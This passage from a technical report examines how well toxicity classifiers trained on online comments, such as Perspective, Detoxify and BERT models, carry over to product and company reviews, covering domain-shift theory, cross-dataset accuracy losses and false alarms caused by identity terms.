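| Prompt | Before September 2020 | February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| "Semen Padang Football Club is an Indonesian professional football club" | 0.87 | 0.01 |
| "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| "Are you developing an IoT product" | 0.78 | 0.02 |
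| "Smartron is an Indian IoT company that" | 0.77 | 0.01 |

"Semen" in the football club's name is the Indonesian word for cement, so a familiar word has a different meaning there. "Arthropods" and "IoT" (short for "internet of things") have no rude meaning, and the older model may have reacted to unfamiliar strings of letters. The score for another prompt, which described the tiny plastic beads used in some cosmetics, fell from 0.76 to 0.03. Several of these sentences could come from a product description, so the errors are relevant to reviews of electronics or cosmetics, although the study scored no reviews.

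The total fall exaggerates how often the older model made such mistakes. The dataset's makers picked the sentences so that a quarter of them scored above 0.75 on the older model. That quarter included many of the older model's false alarms, so almost any different model would have scored those sentences lower on average. Pozzobon and colleagues also compared the models' scores only with each other, not with human labels. The prompts in the table are obviously harmless, but they come from a list of the ten largest falls.

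The update raised some scores, moving 232 prompts above 0.5. The largest increases were for prompts with slurs or unusual swear words. "They have made assloads of animated shorts" went from 0.14 to 0.60. The older model had apparently failed to detect the swear word, but the sentence insults nobody, so the new score may be no more accurate as a measure of toxicity.

These changes matter when reading older research. Jigsaw did not announce every update, and a study that ran Perspective on reviews in 2020 could have reached quite different results in 2023. When researchers rescored the outputs of 37 language models in HELM, a public benchmark, the share of toxic outputs changed for 13 of them, and one model moved from 35th place to 23rd.

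### The domain adaptation bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a classifier can do in a new domain. For any classifier *h* in a family of possible classifiers,

*εₜ*(*h*) ≤ *εₛ*(*h*) + ½*d* + λ.

Here *εₜ*(*h*) is the target error, the share of reviews that the classifier labels wrongly. The source error, *εₛ*(*h*), is the share of comments that it labels wrongly, which a developer can measure on ordinary test data.

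Any two classifiers in the family disagree on some fraction of comments and some fraction of reviews. The distance between the domains, *d*, is twice the largest difference between these two fractions across all pairs. For example, two classifiers might agree on every comment but disagree on 30% of reviews, because the product words they treat differently never occur in comments. Then ½*d* is at least 0.3.

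The final term, λ, is the lowest combined error on comments and reviews that any single classifier in the family could achieve. It is large when the same text often needs different labels in the two domains. Suppose 1% of comments and 1% of reviews consisted only of the words "absolute garbage", and these were toxic as a comment but harmless as a review. Every classifier would mislabel them in one domain, so λ would be at least 0.01, five times the prevalence of toxic reviews in the example above.

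The proof compares *h* with *h\**, the classifier that achieves λ. The error of *h* on reviews is at most the error of *h\** on reviews plus the share of reviews on which the two disagree. That share is at most the share of comments on which they disagree plus ½*d*. Their disagreement on comments is at most the sum of their errors on comments. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

If a researcher estimates the distance from *m* unlabelled texts in each domain, the bound holds with probability 1 − δ and gains a further term,

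4√[(2*v* log(2*m*) + log(2/δ)) / *m*],

where *v* is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family of classifiers is. The term shrinks as the samples grow, but very slowly for large neural networks. With *v* at 100 million, roughly the number of weights in BERT, and *m* at 439,163, the number of company reviews, it is over 300. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound would allow any result at all.

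The bound is more useful as a guide to what can go wrong than as an estimate of the error. Ben-David and colleagues applied it to Amazon reviews, using linear classifiers to separate positive reviews from negative ones. They note that reviews of different products have "widely different vocabularies", but that a single good classifier probably exists for all of them, since words of praise and complaint mostly keep their meaning. They therefore ignored λ. As the theory suggests, classifiers trained on more distant product categories made more errors on clothing reviews. The estimated distances for books and DVDs were still well above one half, so even those estimates gave little information about the actual error.

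Ignoring λ is much less safe when moving from comments to reviews, because concept shift is likely and nobody can estimate λ without labelled reviews. Overall error is also a poor measure when toxicity is rare. If 0.2% of reviews are toxic, a classifier that never flags anything has an error of 0.2% but a recall of zero.

Some later bounds replace λ with the average difference between the two domains' labelling rules. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that this difference has no definite value if some target texts lie outside the range of the source data, because nobody can say how comment readers would label a kind of text that never occurs among comments. Their alternative measure matches source texts with nearby target texts and compares the labels of each pair. Estimating it from data requires labels from both domains. They tested it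 on enzymes and images.

### Measuring how far apart two domains are

Three common measures of distance need no labels. Jaccard overlap is the number of words that two vocabularies share, divided by the number of words in either. Take these toy vocabularies:

- Comments: article, edit, vote, idiot, kill, great
- Reviews: mattress, battery, price, smell, kill, great

They share two words out of ten, so the overlap is 0.2.

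Jensen–Shannon divergence also takes account of how often each word occurs. If *p* and *q* are a word's shares of the comments and the reviews, and *m* is the average of the two, the divergence is

½ Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log₂(*q*/*m*),

summed over all words, with zero for any word that is absent. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no words in common. If the six words in each toy vocabulary are equally frequent, "kill" and "great" add nothing, and each of the other words adds half of its share of one-sixth. The eight unshared words give 8/12, or 0.67.

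Proxy A-distance approximates the distance in the theory, which is too hard to compute exactly. To measure it, a researcher trains a second classifier to tell comments from reviews. If that classifier has an error rate of *e* on equal numbers of each, the proxy A-distance is 2(1 − 2*e*), which is 2 for perfect separation and 0 for guessing.

The toy example also shows why the distance between two vocabularies does not by itself predict how much accuracy a classifier loses. "Mattress" and "battery" increase the distance, although they may have no effect on a toxicity score. "Kill" reduces it, because both vocabularies contain the word, although it may well cause false alarms. If the reviewers wrote "lamp" instead of "kill", the overlap would fall to 1 in 11 and the divergence would rise to 0.83, but the classifier would probably make fewer mistakes.

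Measures of distance between domains work best where the labelling rule is stable. Kashyap and colleagues compared 12 of them with the accuracy that models lost in new domains. For sentiment in product and film reviews, the correlation was 0.71 for Jensen–Shannon divergence and 0.54 for proxy A-distance. Measures based on word counts did better on this task than those based on contextual representations, although the latter can in principle detect a change of meaning. The researchers assumed that the labelling rule did not change, and they warn that other differences, such as the mix of labels, can make these measures unreliable.

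Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, found that the result also depends on how loss is measured. Suppose a model scores 90 in its source domain and 75 in the target domain, where a model trained on target data would score 80. The loss is 15 points compared with the model's source score but 5 compared with the target-trained model, because the target domain is harder. For sentiment, mostly in Amazon reviews, Jensen–Shannon divergence had a correlation of 0.43 with the loss from the source score and 0.73 with the loss relative to the target-trained model. For answering questions about Wikipedia articles, both correlations were close to zero.

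None of those tasks involved toxicity. Ren and colleagues studied offensive language and measured distance from the training comments, but they used posts from Chinese social platforms, not reviews. Two of the platforms, Weibo and Xiaohongshu, were almost equally far from the training comments, with proxy A-distances of 1.67 and 1.69. Yet the classifier's F1 was 0.43 on Weibo and 0.22 on Xiaohongshu. The test sets had nearly the same share of offensive posts, but about half of those from Weibo were sarcastic or otherwise indirect, compared with 86% of those from Xiaohongshu, and the classifier missed most of these.

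## How much accuracy do classifiers lose on text from a new source?

When researchers train an abuse classifier on one labelled dataset and test it on another, its F1 typically falls, by 2 points out of 100 in some cases and by more than 30 in others. The classifier may miss more abuse, flag more harmless text, or both, and F1 alone does not show which. Most of these experiments use social media posts. Several concern hate speech, which attacks people for belonging to a group, or offensive language in general, so their labels only partly match Jigsaw's definition of toxicity.

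### Early tests on tweets

*Studying Generalisability Across Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Swamy, Jamatia and Gambäck, 2019) compared four sets of English tweets. The Waseem set labels tweets as racist, sexist or neither, though nearly all the racist ones were no longer on Twitter by 2019. The Davidson and Founta sets separate hateful tweets from merely offensive or abusive ones, and OLID labels tweets as offensive or not. The researchers reduced all these labels to abusive and non-abusive, fine-tuned a BERT model on 80% of each set, and tested every model on the remaining 20% of all four. The table gives the macro F1 scores.

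| Trained on | Tested on Waseem | Davidson | Founta | OLID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Davidson | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Founta | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| OLID | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

Models lost between 2 points (trained on Davidson, tested on Founta) and 35 points (trained on Waseem, tested on Davidson) compared with their scores on test tweets from their own dataset. The OLID model gained 14 points on the Founta tweets, but only because those tweets are easier to classify. Every transferred model scored lower than a model trained on the target dataset, by up to 41 points. All four datasets came from Twitter, so a classifier can lose this much even when the new text comes from the same platform.

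Swamy and colleagues also ran an OLID-trained classifier on the other three sets and reported the share of each class it flagged, which separates misses from false alarms. It flagged 97% of the abusive Founta tweets but only 43% of the sexist Waseem tweets. It also flagged 9% of the tweets labelled normal in the Founta set and 31% of those labelled neither hateful nor offensive in the Davidson set. Davidson's team had collected tweets by searching for words from a hate speech lexicon, so profanity is common even in the harmless ones.

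Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko made a longer jump, from Wikipedia comments to tweets. They trained BERT on the Wikipedia toxicity data and tested it on a pool of Founta and Waseem tweets. Macro F1 on the whole pool was 0.90, but the results varied greatly by class:

| Class of tweet | Number | Flagged as toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive (Founta) | 27,150 | 94% |
| Hateful (Founta) | 4,965 | 62% |
| Racist (Waseem) | 1,976 | 35% |
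| Sexist (Waseem) | 3,430 | 26% |
| Normal (Founta) | 53,851 | 4% |

The racist and sexist tweets make up only 6% of the pool, so the classifier could miss most of them and still get a high overall score. If prevalence were 1% instead of the pool's 41%, and overall recall (about 80%) and the false positive rate stayed the same, only about one flag in six would be correct.

### Different topics and different definitions

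Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko distinguish two reasons for these losses. The source and target datasets can cover different topics, or their creators can define abuse differently. In the terms used earlier, the first is mainly covariate shift and the second is concept shift.

Founta's raters looked for strongly impolite, rude or hurtful language, which is close to the definition of toxicity used for the Wikipedia labels. The Waseem rules cover only racism and sexism, but they include tweets that unjustifiably criticise a minority or defend xenophobia, which someone can do politely.

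Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko tested the effect of topic by sorting the tweets into the topics they had found on Wikipedia. The classifier caught 65% of hateful tweets on general topics and 43% of those on topics closest to Wikipedia itself, a gap of 22 points. Among tweets on general topics, it caught 94% of the abusive ones and 29% of the sexist ones, a gap of 65 points, so the way each class was defined seems to have mattered more than topic.

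The comparison is confounded because sexist tweets are also less openly abusive. In a topic made up almost entirely of obscenities, the classifier caught every sexist tweet but also flagged 74% of the few normal tweets. Obscene words triggered the classifier regardless of the definition, which improved recall but caused false alarms.

Differences in topic and differences in what counts as toxic need different remedies. Adding harmless comments about products such as mattresses to the training data could help a classifier handle the topics of reviews. If a review site and Jigsaw disagree about what counts as toxic, someone has to relabel the text under the site's rules.

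Gajewska (2026), in *A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media*, trained two Polish models, Polish BERT and HerBERT, on harmful comments of all kinds from the site Wykop.pl. She then tested them on Facebook comments about a female celebrity, labelled for the narrower category of misogyny. Polish BERT's F1 fell from 0.875 to 0.568, and HerBERT's fell from 0.830 to 0.507. When trained on the misogyny data instead, they reached 0.753 and 0.760 respectively. The Facebook comments were harder to classify, but most of the loss came from training on a different source.

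The two models had the same training data and similar F1 scores, but they made different errors. If the 174 test comments had the same mix of labels as the whole dataset, the published scores imply that Polish BERT caught about 43% of the misogynistic comments and flagged 27% of the neutral ones. HerBERT caught about 72% but flagged 66% of the neutral ones. Polish BERT would be too lenient for a moderator, and HerBERT would flag too many neutral comments to be usable.

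The balance of the training data can have a similar effect. Swamy and colleagues concluded that datasets with a larger share of abuse generalise better. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko varied that share within the Wikipedia data. With equal numbers of toxic and normal comments, the classifier caught more abusive tweets but also flagged more normal ones than it did with ten normal comments for each toxic one, and macro F1 barely changed (0.896 against 0.899). Increasing a balanced training set from 10,000 to 30,000 comments made no difference to average accuracy.

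### Failure in both directions

In *ToxSyn-PT*, Brito, Dollis and colleagues (2026) found that training a model on polite prejudice instead of social media comments did not improve its results on both kinds of text. They used GPT-4o mini to write about 53,000 Portuguese sentences, most of them hostile or friendly statements about nine minority groups, and had people label 5,208 of them as a test set. They then trained the same BERT model separately on these sentences and on three sets of social media comments.

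The model trained on ToLD-BR, one of the social media sets, caught 78% of the toxic tweets in its own test set but only 10 of the 2,472 generated toxic sentences about minorities. The best of the three social media models caught 20% of those sentences. The model trained on the generated sentences caught 94% of the toxic text in its own test set and 17% in ToLD-BR.

The ToLD-BR model had a macro F1 of 0.35 on the generated sentences. A classifier that flagged nothing would have scored 0.34, because it would label every harmless sentence correctly. If only 1% of texts are toxic, flagging nothing gives a macro F1 of 0.50.

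Another transfer had the opposite problem. A model trained on OLID-BR, a set of Portuguese social media comments, caught 91% of the offensive Instagram comments in the HateBR set, slightly more than the model trained on HateBR itself. Its macro F1 was only 0.63, against 0.91 for the HateBR model, so the whole loss came from inoffensive comments that it flagged as offensive.

Brito and colleagues conclude that detecting insults on social media and detecting hostility towards minorities are distinct tasks. Part of the gap may instead come from writing style, since a language model wrote the text on one side of the comparison and probably writes differently from people on Twitter.

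Lowering the threshold would make a classifier catch more abuse, but this helps only if the classifier still ranks abusive texts above harmless ones. In *Self-Train, Then Buy*, Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026) trained BERT on one English hate speech dataset and tested it on another, covering all six ordered pairs of three datasets. The mean AUC on the new data was 0.672, which means BERT ranked a hateful post above a non-hateful one only about two times in three. Changing the threshold cannot correct that. LLaMA-3 8B, a language model used with prompts, reached 0.874 on the same posts, so unclear labels cannot explain most of BERT's errors.

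### Four Chinese platforms

Ren and colleagues trained their classifier on COLD, a set of 37,480 Chinese comments about race, gender and region. On COLD's test comments, it caught 88% of the offensive ones and wrongly flagged roughly a fifth of the normal ones. The researchers then labelled 500 comments each from the question-and-answer site Zhihu, the forum site Tieba, Weibo and Xiaohongshu, and ran the classifier on them before and after adapting it. The false positive rates in the table are calculated from their published precision, recall and class counts.

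| Platform | Proxy A-distance from COLD | Recall before | Recall after | False positive rate before | False positive rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhihu | 0.96 | 53% | 68% | 31% | 33% |
| Tieba | 1.32 | 49% | 73% | 31% | 42% |
| Weibo | 1.67 | 34% | 61% | 11% | 33% |
| Xiaohongshu | 1.69 | 14% | 49% | 9% | 30% |

On the two platforms closer to its training data, the unadapted classifier missed more abuse and raised more false alarms than on COLD. On the two most distant platforms, it missed even more abuse, including 144 of 168 offensive comments on Xiaohongshu, but raised fewer false alarms.

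Some of these errors are disputable. The annotators agreed only moderately (kappa 0.55). The researchers examined 192 cases in which the classifier and the label disagreed. They judged the classifier wrong in 59% and the label wrong in 18%, and called the rest borderline.

To adapt the classifier, Ren and colleagues ran it on more comments from each platform and collected mistakes that were either confident (it gave the wrong label a probability of at least 0.85) or marginal (between 0.50 and 0.60). They expected the confident mistakes to contain mostly sarcasm and other indirect abuse, and the marginal ones mostly new slang. They took 50 false alarms and 50 misses from each platform, and used 320 of these 400 comments to continue training and 80 to check progress.

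Recall rose on every platform, but so did false alarms. On Xiaohongshu, misses fell from 144 to 85 while false alarms rose from 30 to 100 among 332 normal comments. Overall accuracy fell there and on Weibo. The researchers call the loss of precision a reasonable trade-off, which may be true where a third of comments are offensive. But if only 0.2% of texts were toxic, about one flag in 300 would be correct at the adapted classifier's Xiaohongshu rates. The researchers did not test how much of the gain in recall a lower threshold would have achieved without retraining.

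The effect of retraining depended on which comments were used. Retraining on 320 randomly chosen comments lowered macro F1 across the platforms from 0.44 to 0.37, while retraining on 320 of the classifier's mistakes raised it to 0.54. The mistakes still worked better, though by a smaller margin, when both sets had the same size and share of offensive comments. However, finding 320 mistakes requires someone to label many more than 320 comments. Retraining can also make a classifier perform worse on the original kind of text. *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (2026) examines this problem.

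### Posts about games and captions on videos

Players' discussion of commercial games is probably the closest text in these experiments to product reviews. In *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied otome games, which are romance games aimed mainly at women. They used Perspective's definition of toxicity to label 4,308 posts from Weibo and Reddit, some of them about other games. They added a rule that criticism of the product, even with swearing, is not toxic unless it insults, threatens or harasses a person, group or character. For example, they count "This update offers too little content for its price" as non-toxic.

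The study tested seven detectors. The first three in the table are general-purpose tools, and the other four are language models from 2024 and early 2025 with a prompt written for the task.

| Detector | Weibo precision | Weibo recall | Reddit precision | Reddit recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| COLD classifier | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
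| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.37 |

On Reddit, three in four of the posts Perspective flagged were not toxic, and it missed 61% of the toxic ones. These results overstate its performance, because Zhang and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave it the best F1 on the same posts. Those thresholds were 0.28 on Weibo and 0.20 on Reddit, so at the usual 0.5 it would have caught no more toxic posts, and probably fewer. The COLD classifier, built for Chinese, caught no toxic posts on English-language Reddit but still had an accuracy of 95%, above Perspective's 93%.

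The posts differ from reviews in that players form attachments to the characters, and about a third of the toxic Reddit posts insult a character. Another 22% target game developers, which is closer to what a company might find in its reviews.

In *Beyond Toxic*, Korotkova and Chung (2023) tested toxicity data on brand safety, the commercial task of finding content that companies would not want beside their advertisements. They trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on existing datasets and tested it on 37,352 English captions of social media videos. The model trained on Wikipedia comments had an F1 of 0.67 on Wikipedia comments and 0.25 on the captions. The model trained on Civil Comments had an F1 of 0.69 on Civil Comments and 0.14 on the captions.

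Some of this loss comes from a difference in definitions, because brand safety also covers drugs, weapons, crime and spam. To reduce that difference, Korotkova and Chung kept only the captions that were safe or labelled as hate speech or obscenity. The Wikipedia model's F1 rose only to 0.28. The filtering also made unsafe captions rarer, which by itself lowers F1, so the improvement was probably somewhat larger than the score suggests. The captions are also short and full of hashtags, averaging about 81 characters, against 383 for the Wikipedia comments.

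Korotkova and Chung do not report precision and recall, but their F1 scores can be compared with the result of flagging everything. Flagging every caption would have given an F1 of about 0.30, better than the Wikipedia model. The same model's score of 0.90 on the Davidson tweets does not show that it transferred well, because 83% of those test tweets are offensive or hateful and flagging all of them would have scored 0.91.

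### Software developers' messages

Programmers use violent and dirty words for harmless things. In *A Benchmark Study of the Contemporary Toxicity Detectors on Software Engineering Interactions*, Sarker, Turzo and Bosu (2020) labelled 6,533 code review comments, in which developers check each other's changes, and 4,140 messages from a developers' chat room. They ran five detectors on both sets and on 3,000 comments from Jigsaw's Wikipedia test data. The table gives precision, then recall, for Perspective and two models trained on the Wikipedia data, one based on BERT and the other a convolutional network.

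| Detector | Wikipedia comments | Chat messages | Code reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.76, 0.99 | 0.71, 0.81 | 0.40, 0.76 |
| BERT | 0.89, 0.83 | 0.89, 0.52 | 0.66, 0.25 |
| Convolutional network | 0.90, 0.83 | 0.90, 0.51 | 0.71, 0.29 |

On code reviews, Perspective's main problem was false alarms, while the other two models missed about three-quarters of the toxic comments. All three did better on chat, which is less formal and contains more swearing.

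Many false alarms came from words with a technical sense. Developers kill processes, remove dead code, dump data and find junk or garbage in memory. One wrote "let's kill them" about unneeded code. The detectors also flagged modest remarks such as "Maybe a stupid question". Ignoring the technical words would make the detectors miss some real insults, because the researchers also found "garbage" used to insult a colleague's code. STRUDEL, an earlier detector built for developers' messages, replaced technical words with neutral ones and added a politeness score to Perspective's. On code reviews it had a precision of 0.35, lower than Perspective alone. *Analyzing Toxicity in Open Source Software Communications* (2024) cites it as a developer-specific tool that failed to generalise from GitHub issues to other developer messages.

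Sarker and colleagues sampled every code review comment that Perspective had scored above 0.5 (3,213 of about 1.34 million) and a random 3,320 of the rest, spread evenly over five bands of scores. Since the sample includes essentially all the comments Perspective flagged, its precision of about 0.40 on the sample should hold for all 1.34 million. Its false positive rate on all the comments must be very low, because it flagged only 0.24% of them. Its recall is probably well below the 0.76 measured on the sample, because the sample includes so few of the comments it didn't flag.

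Their definition of toxicity is also broad. It includes flirtation, insults to a person's work and any swearing, so some of the apparent misses may be comments that Wikipedia's raters would also have labeled non-toxic.

When Sarker and colleagues retrained the two Wikipedia models on code reviews, F1 rose from 0.37 to 0.73 for BERT and from 0.41 to 0.88 for the convolutional network. Such training can carry over to similar text. *The Landscape of Toxicity* (2025) tested ToxiCR, a detector trained on code reviews, on sentences from locked GitHub discussions and measured 87% recall, the same as on code reviews. But much toxicity among developers is hard to spot by vocabulary. According to *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026), it often consists of dismissive or condescending remarks.

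### What probably carries over to reviews

Nobody seems to have published a test that compares the output of a classifier trained on comments with human toxicity labels on product or company reviews. *Effect of Toxic Review Content on Overall Product Sentiment* (2022) uses automatic toxicity scores to study product reviews but does not test the classifier that produced them. Any claim about error rates on reviews is therefore inferred from other kinds of text.

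Classifiers trained on comments probably miss a lot of abuse in reviews. Recall fell in most of these experiments, across several languages, and it fell furthest where abuse was indirect, as it is in the restaurant review about cooking a dog. Slurs and strong swearing should be easier to catch in reviews, as they were on Twitter and in developers' chat.

False positives are harder to predict, since they rose in some transfers and fell in others. Detoxify flagged few company reviews in the NLPGuard study, so its false positive rate there must have been far below the 30% seen on Zhihu and Tieba. The low flag rate doesn't show how much abuse Detoxify missed.

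F1 probably won't fall by the same amount on reviews, because most of these test sets contain far more abuse than published reviews do. Some of the vocabulary problems should still occur, since product reviewers also write about junk, garbage and things that are dead, and call themselves stupid for buying something. Whether a flag is an error depends on the site. Yelp allows colourful language, so a profane review that Sarker and colleagues would label toxic could be acceptable there, and a classifier trained on their labels would flag it wrongly.

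## Why do identity words cause false alarms, and what changes in reviews?

An identity term is a word that names a social group, such as "gay" or "Muslim". If such a word appeared mostly in insults in the training comments, a toxicity classifier tends to flag harmless text that contains it. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) studied this problem at Jigsaw after early classifiers trained on Wikipedia comments gave high toxicity scores to sentences like "I am a gay man". The company-review study found that identity terms influenced Detoxify's flags, but nobody has measured how often they cause false alarms in reviews.

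### How a group's name becomes evidence of toxicity

Dixon and colleagues listed 51 identity terms and counted how often they occurred in the Wikipedia data. The first two columns below give their figures for some of the terms. The last column is calculated from those figures, assuming that 9.6% of comments are toxic, as in the researchers' test set. Its values are approximate because the published percentages are rounded.

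| Term | Share of toxic comments with the term | Share of all comments with the term | Share of comments with the term that are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| white | 0.90% | 0.70% | 12% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

"Gay" occurred in roughly 640 of the 127,820 training comments, and about 370 of those were toxic. Labelling every comment that contained the word as toxic would therefore have been right more often than not. The researchers' classifiers were neural networks that could in principle use the surrounding words to tell an insult from a self-description, but they were trained on only about 270 harmless comments containing "gay", and they overgeneralised.

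These counts do not explain every false alarm. "Bisexual" appears to have the second-highest false positive rate in the researchers' chart, after "queer". Yet it was rarer in toxic comments than in comments overall, and only about 40 training comments contained it. The network may have treated it like "gay" and "lesbian" because people use the three words in similar contexts. If so, a term that hardly ever occurs in the training comments could still cause false alarms in reviews.

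Toxic comments tend to be short, and the imbalance for identity terms was worse among short comments. Borkan and colleagues found that the first version of Perspective was also more biased on short comments than on long ones. This could be a problem for sites like Google, where half of the reviews had fewer than 100 characters.

### Adding harmless examples

An ordinary set of test comments reveals little about this problem, so Dixon and colleagues wrote sentence templates and put each identity term into them. "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" is non-toxic whatever the term, and "I hate all ___" is toxic. This gave them 77,000 short texts, half of them toxic. Since every term appears in the same sentences, differences in error rates between terms must come from the terms themselves. The researchers added up these differences for false positives:

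Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|,

where FPR is the false positive rate on all the templates and FPRₜ is the rate on templates with the term *t*. The sum is zero if the classifier treats every term alike. They calculated a similar sum for false negatives, the toxic texts that a classifier misses.

They then tried to correct the imbalance by adding 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data. The passages contained the terms with the most disproportionate counts, with enough for each term to bring its toxic share into line with the overall share at each text length. The researchers assumed that encyclopedia articles are harmless, and in a check of 1,000 passages, 99.5% were. For comparison, they trained another model with 4,620 randomly chosen passages.

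| Training data | Sum of differences, false positives | Sum of differences, false negatives | AUC on Wikipedia comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments only | 74.13 | 36.73 | 0.960 |
| With random passages | 77.72 | 36.91 | 0.957 |
| With chosen passages | 52.94 | 30.73 | 0.959 |

The published totals exceed 51, the maximum for a sum over 51 terms, so they presumably cover all ten training runs of each model. If so, the average difference in false positive rate fell from about 15 percentage points to between 10 and 11. Adding less than 4% to the training data therefore reduced the difference by almost a third, with hardly any loss of accuracy. The random passages did not help, so the improvement came from the choice of passages, not their number.

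The templates are simple, and Borkan and colleagues later found more bias in real comments than in synthetic sentences. Dixon and colleagues also left for future work the difficulty of words such as "white" and "black", which people use in many contexts.

### Identity terms with other meanings

In reviews, many of the 51 terms often don't refer to social groups. A desk can be black, scissors can be straight, a blind can cover a window, and "Mexican" in a restaurant review usually describes the food.

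The best evidence about such words comes from chess. In June 2020 YouTube blocked Antonio Radić's chess channel for "harmful and dangerous" content and restored it within 24 hours. YouTube gave no specific reason, but Radić suspected that the phrase "black against white" was the cause. In *Are Chess Discussions Racist?*, Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh (2020) ran two hate speech classifiers on 681,995 comments from five chess channels. The classifier trained on tweets flagged 1.25% of the comments, and a BERT model trained on posts from a white supremacist forum flagged 0.43%.

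The researchers read 1,000 of the flagged comments and judged 82.4% of them harmless, 11.9% hateful and the rest unclear. One of the harmless ones begins "White's attack on Black is brutal."

The 82.4% figure is the share of flags that were wrong, so it reflects low precision and is not a false positive rate. The researchers also checked 100 flags from each classifier and found that 87% of the tweet-trained model's flags and 82% of the forum-trained model's were wrong. Multiplying these shares by the flag rates shows that the two models wrongly flagged about 1.1% and 0.35% of all comments. Both rates are low, but hateful chess comments are so rare that false alarms greatly outnumbered correct flags. The same could easily happen with published reviews.

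It is less clear that "black" and "white" would cause as much trouble in furniture reviews. Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh suggest only that these words, along with "attack" and "threat", "possibly" triggered the classifiers. They did not test this, for example by changing "Black" to "Red" and scoring the comments again. Their classifiers had also learned from unusual text, including posts from a white supremacist forum, where "black" usually refers to race, often with hostility. Wikipedia comments containing the word were toxic only slightly more often than other comments, so a classifier trained on them should be much less likely to flag a review of a black desk than a gay couple's hotel review. "Straight" is probably even less likely to cause a false alarm. Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, report that toxicity classifiers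 rated "Some people are gay" toxic but "Some people are straight" non-toxic.

Food reviews may have an odder problem. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, a study from the AI company DeepMind, list seven texts by a language model that got high scores from Perspective, most of them false alarms. Several read like reviews or product descriptions. Five of the seven contain a word beginning with "spic", which is a slur for Hispanic people:

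- "spiciness", in a description of a beer and in praise of a lemony drink
- "spiciest", in a comparison of truffle oils
- "spiccato", a bowing technique, in an advertisement for music lessons
- "spiculatus", part of a species name, in a passage about seafood

Their scores ranged from 0.87 to 0.95. The researchers do not explain the scores, but Perspective seems to have reacted to a slur inside a harmless word. Jigsaw has since updated the model, and later versions may not have this problem.

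### Reviewers who write about themselves

People also use identity terms in reviews in their usual sense. A gay couple may describe how a hotel's staff treated them, and a blind customer may explain whether a phone's screen reader works. These sentences resemble the ones that first alerted Dixon and colleagues to the problem. BERT models have made the same mistake. In *SS-BERT*, Zhao, Zhang and Hopfgartner (2021) trained one on toxic comments, and it wrongly flagged a comment in which a man said he was gay and invited anyone who wanted to chat to comment. According to Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2020), in *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, websites that filter comments with Perspective often censor members of marginalised groups by mistake when they mention their own identity.

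Employees' reports of discrimination are probably even harder for classifiers. An invented review such as "Managers mock the gay staff and never promote anyone black" combines two identity terms with an angry accusation. The reviewer is reporting abuse, not committing it, and people deciding whether to work there would want to read the review.

Some sites also give reviewers a reason to name a group. Customers of a business that Yelp marks as Black-owned may well mention this in their praise. If Yelp's screening of such pages wrongly flagged reviews for containing identity terms, it could delay favourable reviews of the businesses it is meant to protect. There is no public evidence on whether this happens.

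The effect of a false alarm depends on what the site does with it. Dixon and colleagues give the example of a classifier that scores every comment containing "gay" above the threshold. If a website deletes flagged comments, the classifier disadvantages people who write about gay subjects. If moderators read every comment before publication and start with the highest scores, these people's comments may appear sooner than others.

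### Why the average hides the harm

Suppose an identity term occurs in 0.5% of non-toxic reviews, and a classifier flags 20% of these but only 1% of other non-toxic reviews. Of 100,000 non-toxic reviews, the classifier flags 100 of the 500 that contain the term and 995 of the other 99,500. The overall false positive rate is therefore 1.095%, only 0.095 percentage points higher than if the term had no effect. A developer who looked only at the overall rate would miss that the classifier is twenty times as likely to flag a non-toxic review if it contains the term.

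In general, if *q* is the share of non-toxic reviews with the term, *f₁* the false positive rate on those reviews and *f₀* the rate on the rest, the term's share of all false positives is

*qf₁* / (*qf₁* + (1 − *q*)*f₀*).

In the example this is 100 out of 1,095, so 0.5% of the non-toxic reviews account for 9% of the false alarms.

The harm also builds up for people who mention their identity often. If the classifier's errors are independent, someone who uses the term in ten harmless reviews has an 89% chance of having at least one flagged, compared with about 10% for someone who never uses the term.

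A low flag rate does not rule out this kind of harm. Detoxify flagged only 1.6% of the company reviews, or 7,224. A term that occurred in 0.5% of all the reviews would appear in about 2,200 of them, and Detoxify could have flagged every one of those and still had the same overall flag rate.

Checking identity terms one at a time will not reveal every group that a classifier treats badly, because scores can also differ with how people write. Welbl and colleagues found that Perspective scored 27.9% of tweets in African American English above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of tweets in a variety closer to that of white Americans. They did not have people label these tweets, so the gap may not be entirely false alarms.

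### When most of the obvious abuse is gone

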